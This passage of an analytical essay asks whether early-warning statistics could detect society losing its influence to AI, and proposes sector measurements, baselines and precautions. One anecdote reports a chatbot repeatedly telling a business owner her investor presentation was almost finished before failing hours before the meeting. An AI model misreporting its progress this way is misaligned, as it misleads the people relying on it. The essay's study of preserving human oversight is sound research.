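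The share of GDP that goes to labour is a closer measure of influence, and economists have tracked it for far longer. But it covers the whole economy, so a rise elsewhere could offset a fall in call centres, and it changes for many reasons besides AI. It also includes the pay of people who carry out instructions from software, so it could remain high after workers had lost much of their influence.

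### Do these series move together?

The measurements do move together loosely. AI's share of music uploads has risen at every date in the table, while worldwide call center employment has been falling. Over the same months, the two would correlate at close to −1, but each would correlate about as strongly with the calendar date.

The number of AI tracks tripled in nine months, while call center employment has fallen by only roughly 2% a year since its peak. A common driver easily explains this difference in speed. AI is getting better and cheaper everywhere, but its effect on each sector depends on how hard the work is to automate, what customers accept and what the rules allow. Uploading an AI-generated song costs almost nothing and requires nobody's permission, while replacing a call center means rewriting contracts and risking angry customers.

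The differences in direction are harder to explain with a single collective mode, at least one that moves everything the same way. Philippine outsourcing grew while call centers shrank worldwide, and Deezer's rules have largely separated what people hear from what uploaders supply. But these are levels and trends, which could look the same in a society with weak links between sectors and in one with stronger links that is still far from any threshold. A better test would be to observe what happens after something disturbs a single sector.

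### Bans, outages and withdrawals

Accidents and legal orders sometimes interrupt access to AI, which lets researchers study effects they couldn't test by cutting off a whole country. Italy's data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked there for about four weeks in spring 2023. Anthropic withdrew two of its models from June 12 to July 1, 2026. Chatbots also have outages. Researchers could compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere and measure how quickly the affected group's delegation to AI, output and unassisted skills returned to normal.

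Shocks this short can only reveal fast processes. If a variable has a return time of five years, it completes about 1% of its recovery in 19 days, which is too little for any survey to detect. People switching to another chatbot within hours is therefore not evidence that society recovers quickly, because the slow variables would have hardly moved. Switching also makes the shock smaller. Users of the two withdrawn models still had many others, and Italians could get around the ban with software that hid their location.

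Outages provide some evidence of individual dependence. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who depended on chatbots reported distress when the chatbots were unavailable. Sharma and colleagues likewise found heavy users who worried about message limits and lost conversations. But we can't tell from this immediate distress whether these people could relearn what they had stopped doing, or how long that would take.

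Failures of the AI itself are another kind of small shock. A business owner in Beacock and colleagues' study asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her that the work was almost finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She had to do the work herself, but she kept using the chatbot. Among participants who felt that AI made them more capable, even serious errors hardly changed how much they used it. Their reliance seems stable against small disturbances, though the evidence is largely what participants remembered and chose to report.

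Italy's ban affected work, culture and government at the same time, so it is a poor test of whether a change in one spreads to the others. A rule that applies to one sector and lasts for years would be a much better test. If students in New York City and Los Angeles regain skills that students elsewhere keep losing, researchers could check whether they later delegate less at work. They could also check whether patients and doctors in Utah become more willing to accept automated decisions outside medicine as the state loosens oversight. Deezer's exclusion of AI tracks could provide another test if a different service recommended them freely to similar listeners.

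These comparisons would also have problems. Districts that restrict AI may differ from the others in many ways, and their students can still use it at home. Officials may also loosen oversight because public attitudes have already changed, and those attitudes could affect other sectors directly. But rules have known starting dates, so researchers can begin measuring before the next one takes effect.

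### What researchers would need to measure

The most obvious gap is the lack of records that follow the same people over time. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether somebody who asked AI to write one message to a partner was asking it to write all of them a year later. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) notes that most studies of conversations look at the immediate results of assisted tasks, such as success and perceived helpfulness. To detect a slow loss of ability, researchers would have to test the same people without AI every few months.

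Measures of delegation also need to distinguish between kinds of use. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) counted how many conversational turns people took with an AI assistant, and concluded that the count can't separate careful from casual use. A user who took ten turns might have given up control or questioned every suggestion. It would be better to record who proposed the decision, who could have overruled it, and whether anybody did.

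To study whole sectors, researchers would need at least one measure of human influence in each sector, taken on the same dates in several countries. Possible measures include how often officials reject AI recommendations, how much of what people hear was made by people, and how much of a firm's spending a person approves. Researchers would have to take these measurements often enough to show recovery from a shock, and over a long enough period to separate that recovery from the trend.

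Distinguishing an autocorrelation of 0.5 from one of 0.7 at two standard errors takes about 126 observations before the change and as many after it. With monthly data, that is more than ten years for each period. The present series are much too short. The music table has five dates, and the trend in Claude conversations covers about a year. Revelio Labs' record goes back to 2009, but only ten or so of its quarterly readings come after the peak. Weekly data would not help much if the process takes years to recover, because most of the extra readings would repeat the previous week's information. Data from many countries would shorten the wait, but not in proportion to the number of countries, because people in most of them use the same few AI models and get new releases at about the same time.

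## What each view implies for the search for warning signals

The four positions call for different measurements of human influence, but anyone who wants longer records has to choose what to measure before knowing which position is right.

### If there is one collective mode

If a single collective mode governs human influence, researchers should track how fast it recovers from disturbances and whether its variance and autocorrelation are rising. These statistics are useful only when measured in variables that contribute strongly to the mode. Those variables remain partly disturbed long after the others have returned to normal.

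The variable people care about most may not show a warning signal. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* describes a model of a predator that eats only the adults of its prey. As the predators' death rate rises, their population collapses at a fold, yet neither the predators nor the adult prey fluctuate more beforehand. Only the juvenile prey do, and only if random disturbances affect them separately from the other groups. If the disturbances hit only the adults, or hit all three groups equally and simultaneously, no group shows a signal, and autocorrelation even falls as the collapse approaches.

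The reason follows from the model's equations. In the pattern that loses stability, predators move by only 0.09 for every unit that juveniles move, and adults don't move at all. Predators therefore account for less than 1% of the pattern's variance, and disturbing the adults doesn't excite the pattern. When all three death rates rise together, the loss of juveniles and the loss of predators push the system in opposite directions along the pattern, so about 90% of the effect cancels.

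Fishery managers often count only the older fish, so they would miss a warning signal that appears among the young. Labour statistics could have the same gap if AI mainly replaced trainees. The number of experienced lawyers or programmers might look steady for years while the supply of new ones recovered more and more slowly from shocks. It is less of a worry that a shock's effects on the mode will cancel out if the parts of society only reinforce each other, because a shock that hurts every sector then pushes the mode in one direction. With enough backlash against AI, the effects could cancel.

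### If there are a few modes or separate thresholds

If society has a few modes, or if each sector has its own threshold, researchers should test each sector, or each group of sectors that recover together, because an overall index can hide a loss in one of them. Suppose an index averages 50 unconnected sectors that all recover at rate 1, and the rate in one sector falls to 0.1. That sector's variance rises tenfold, and its lag-one autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. The index's variance rises by 18%, and its autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.46. Researchers with 120 observations from before the change and 120 from after it could not distinguish these increases in the index from noise. If the sector then loses all human influence, the index falls by at most 2%.

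Separate tests produce more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 50 independent tests will produce 2.5 on average, and at least one 92% of the time. A stricter standard for each test would reduce false alarms but also miss more real signals. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends estimating both error rates for the available data before relying on any signal. It finds that reliable detection can be difficult even under favourable assumptions.

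A signal can be accurate for one sector without warning of trouble in the others. In networks of plants and pollinators, specialist pollinators die out early, so ecologists have regarded them as good indicators of collapse. *Landscape quantifies the intermediate state and transition dynamics in ecological networks* finds that they probably give false warnings of complete collapse, because many pollinators can disappear while the network settles into an intermediate state. The species that survive in that state give earlier and more accurate warnings of the final collapse. Similarly, translators could lose most of their influence while judges keep theirs. To learn whether society as a whole is in trouble, researchers would also have to watch the sectors that AI has changed least.

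A sector may also collapse without any warning in its own data because another sector triggers the collapse. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* simulates a slow system that affects one twenty times faster. When the slow system affected the fast one only during its own collapse, forecasts based on the fast system's fluctuations were no better than random until that collapse was under way. When the influence was always present, the forecasts kept some skill. If a sudden wave of job losses led a government to hand its welfare system to AI as an emergency measure, the welfare offices' earlier records would have given no warning, but labour market data might have.

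### If influence drifts along many dimensions

Under many-dimensional drift, whether recovery from disturbances slows is unrelated to the danger. The variables change because conditions change, which gives no reason to expect their recovery rates to change. The useful measures are levels and trends, such as how many decisions people still make, how often they overrule AI systems, and how well they work without those systems.

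Drift has no natural threshold, so people have to agree on limits themselves. Suppose officials can still overrule the AI system in 90% of benefit decisions, the share falls by 4 percentage points a year, and parliament wants it never to drop below 60%. If new rules and training take three years to work, the response has to start well above the limit:

trigger = limit + annual decline × response time = 60 + 4 × 3 = 72%

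The country reaches this trigger after four and a half years. If it waited until the share fell to 60%, the share would reach 48% before the response took effect. The limit is a political choice that parliament can make without knowing whether society has an order parameter.

Measuring only current levels of human influence can miss a loss of the ability to reverse delegation. An office might still have a person sign every decision long after its staff have forgotten how to make those decisions themselves. Regular tests would reveal this. The office would do some of its work without AI, then record the errors, the extra time and how long the staff took to regain their former standard. It should compare these results with the staff's earlier results rather than the AI's, because the AI will have improved in the meantime. The tests should also check whether anyone still has the authority to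 cancel the system and whether people can read its records.

How often to test depends on how fast people lose the skill. Hospitals could use simulated patients, so that nobody's treatment depends on the result.

### Signals without a collapse

Even if human influence has a collective mode, slow recovery is ambiguous, because it can also precede the harmless transitions that Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) studied. A variation on the equation for the ball in the valley illustrates this:

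dx/dt = −x³ − 0.1x + φ

This landscape has a single valley for every value of φ. As φ falls from 1.1 to 0, x slides from 1 to 0 and the return rate drops from 3.1 to 0.1, so recovery takes 31 times as long. x never jumps, and it retraces the same path if φ rises again. Someone who saw only the slower recovery could not tell this gradual change from the approach to an abrupt one. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identify classes of systems that always show warning signals although they have no critical transition.

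Conditions can also change direction. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* includes a simulation in which the control parameter approaches the threshold and then turns back. The fall in the return rate was real, but extrapolating it predicted a collapse that did not happen. Strict new laws on AI could similarly reverse the pressure on human influence.

Financial markets are among the few social systems with long records of frequent observations. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* concludes that financial crashes are probably not critical transitions. Variability rose before every known crash in the study, so it might still be useful as a warning. But it also rose strongly seven times when no crash followed, and it did not indicate when a crash would come. Even for lakes, a classic example of systems with tipping points, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023)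 concluded that early-warning signals have limited applicability to real data.

Studies of past collapses can make warning signals look more reliable than they are. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares this to a prosecutor who confuses the chance that an innocent person matches the evidence with the chance that a person who matches it is innocent. Researchers who select only systems that collapsed can make a similar mistake. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that tipped purely by chance, without becoming less stable, and common warning statistics still produced too many false positives. This is probably because a system that crosses a ridge by chance needs an unusual run of pushes in one direction, which looks like slow recovery. Fitting explicit models to the data reduced the problem. The same bias could affect the Pueblo and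 Neolithic results.

### When conditions change too fast

Slowing can also fail as a warning when society cannot keep up with the changes around it, which is a real possibility given how quickly AI is improving. Nathaniel, Roesch and colleagues (2026), in *Koopman Early Warning Signals for Bifurcation and Rate-Induced Tipping*, simulated systems that tip because conditions change too quickly. Autocorrelation and variance could rise whether or not a run tipped.

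Their alternative uses a small set of patterns to predict a system's next state from its present state and its driver. If the prediction error grows, the system may no longer be keeping up with the driver. They tried this on ten runs of a climate model, including two where the Atlantic overturning circulation became much weaker. With the flow of sea ice through the Denmark Strait as the driver, the error rose earlier and more strongly in those two runs than in the other eight.

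Applying the method to human influence would be difficult. Some drivers were much more informative than others, and it is unclear whether the driver for society should be AI's capability, price or adoption. Nathaniel and colleagues also warn that a rising error is hard to interpret without comparable cases that did not tip. There is no world without AI to compare with this one, and countries that adopt AI slowly would be only a partial substitute because they use many of the same models.

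To anticipate collapses caused by large shocks, Fang and colleagues suggest looking for flickering, in which a system switches back and forth between two stable states. In society, this might mean public agencies repeatedly handing a task to AI and taking it back, but ordinary trial and error could produce the same pattern.

### Warnings from incomplete data

Researchers will never be able to observe every variable in a society. Kato and Masuda (2026), in *Early warning signals for synchronization transitions from partial observations*, studied how much one can learn from a few. Their model consists of oscillators that each have their own pace but are drawn towards the rhythm of their neighbours. Once the attraction is strong enough, many of them move in step. The networks had between 43 and 217 members, and Kato and Masuda observed only three to five of them. The table gives the percentage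 of simulations in which each statistic revealed the transition in advance:

| Members observed | Fluctuation of each member around its own trend | Agreement among the members | Variance of that agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A few, chosen by their behaviour near the threshold | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| A few, the best connected | 91 | 76 | 5 |
| A few at random | 82 | 38 | 2 |
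| A few, the least connected | 35 | 9 | 0 |

With complete data, all three statistics worked. With data from only a few members, the variance of their agreement almost never gave a warning, but the fluctuations of the individual members often did. This is a reason to calculate warning statistics for each measure of human influence separately, not only for an index that combines a few of them. Selecting the best members requires observing every member at least once, so a thorough survey of all sectors would have to come first. Kato and Masuda could not measure false alarms, because all their simulations moved towards the transition. Their model also describes separate parts starting to move together, not a collapse.

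Another approach is to compare many places or sectors at one time instead of following one for decades, but they differ for reasons unrelated to any threshold. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, deal with this by subtracting each element's own earlier value before calculating the variance between elements. They tested the method on 40 networks in ten scenarios. In eight scenarios, the corrected variance gave an accelerating signal in at least 85% of networks, and in the worst scenario it did so in 60%. The uncorrected variance often fell as the tipping point approached, and it succeeded in at most 20% of networks in the four scenarios where links between elements weakened.

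A single snapshot of a network, corrected by subtracting each element's earlier value, was more informative than 200 measurements of one element, and a random fifth of the elements did almost as well as all of them. Dividing by the earlier value instead would let researchers compare measures with different units, such as wages and court decisions. But the earlier values must come from a time when the system was far from its threshold. For human influence that probably means before AI was widespread, so some of these values may already be lost.

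The correction doesn't help with a mode that moves all elements equally, as in the three-sector model. Masuda also shows that a single snapshot becomes very imprecise close to the threshold, where the standard deviation of the measured variance is about 1.4 times its average. In roughly one snapshot in four, the measured variance would then be less than a tenth of the expected value. A second snapshot soon afterwards would hardly help, because the slow mode would have barely moved.

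Bandara and colleagues used only stylized models with fixed networks, and every simulation contained a tipping point. Their method reduces the data needed to detect an approaching transition, but researchers cannot use it to determine whether one exists.

### What an alarm or silence is worth

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that people will permanently lose most of their influence, whether or not a collective mode exists. If a mode exists, a warning signal appears in 70% of dangerous cases and 30% of safe ones. Under drift, it appears in 30% of both, so it gives no information about the danger.

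If the mode certainly exists, 20 out of 100 cases are dangerous. The alarm goes off in 14 of those and in 24 of the 80 safe cases. The probability of danger is therefore 14/38, or 37%, when there is an alarm and 6/62, or 10%, when there isn't. Most alarms are false, even though 70% of dangerous cases produce one.

Now suppose the mode has only a 25% chance of existing. The signal then fires in 40% of dangerous cases (0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 30%) and still in 30% of safe ones:

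| Probability that a collective mode exists | Danger after an alarm | Danger after silence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 37% | 10% |
| 25% | 25% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% | 20% |

At 25%, silence is barely reassuring. Even if a very large number of independent signals of this kind all stayed silent, the danger would never fall below about 16%, because silence cannot rule out drift. Three independent alarms, however, would raise the danger to about 50%. Evidence from real signals would accumulate more slowly, since many would rely on the same data.

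Suppose a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 15%. Someone who was sure the mode exists would drop the precaution after one signal showed no warning, but someone who thought there was a 25% chance that it exists should keep the precaution no matter how many signals showed no warning.

### Whether to search at all

The best argument for searching is that it takes little extra work. Most of the data would be worth collecting anyway, and once researchers have it, calculating variance and autocorrelation takes almost no additional effort. Tests of unassisted skill and records of overruled AI decisions show levels and trends, which matter under drift. Researchers can also estimate how strongly sectors are coupled by measuring how a shock to one affects the others. If a collapse would be permanent, even a small chance of advance warning could justify the effort.

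The argument against the search is that people could respond badly to the results. A government that wanted to delegate more, or a company that sells AI systems, could cite the absence of a signal as evidence of safety. Others might agree that precautions are necessary but delay them until a signal appears. That could be too late, since recovery in Jolakoski and colleagues' model slowed markedly only near the fold. Warnings that come too early can also cause problems, since people may bear the burden of precautions long before they need them, or stop listening after a few false alarms.

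On balance the search seems worthwhile, but only under a rule that an alarm should lead to closer investigation and the absence of one should not delay or cancel any precaution. Publishing this rule and the expected rate of false alarms before anyone sees the results would help, though governments may not stick to the rule. If money is short, it should go first to measuring levels of human influence and testing whether people can still take back decisions they have delegated, because those measurements are useful whichever view is right.

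### Actions that make sense in any case

Some precautions do not depend on finding a signal. People can keep the ability to take work back from AI by practising without it, training newcomers, and preserving the legal power to overrule or replace AI systems. These precautions may keep society further from a fold, if there is one, and make recovery easier after crossing it. They also keep the loss of human influence reversible if there is only drift.

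It also makes sense to record baselines now, separately for each sector, and to stagger adoption so that some schools, offices and hospitals start using AI later than comparable ones. The later adopters would provide a comparison group and a reserve of people who can still do the work. Slower adoption also gives institutions more time to adjust, although it can't prevent a fold if the pressure from AI eventually passes the threshold.

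Governments can agree on limits on delegation to AI in courts, security forces and other areas where mistakes would be hard to undo, and decide in advance who must act when delegation nears a limit. Doing so gives up some of the savings that AI offers. Because countries and companies compete, the limits will be easier to keep if rivals adopt them together.
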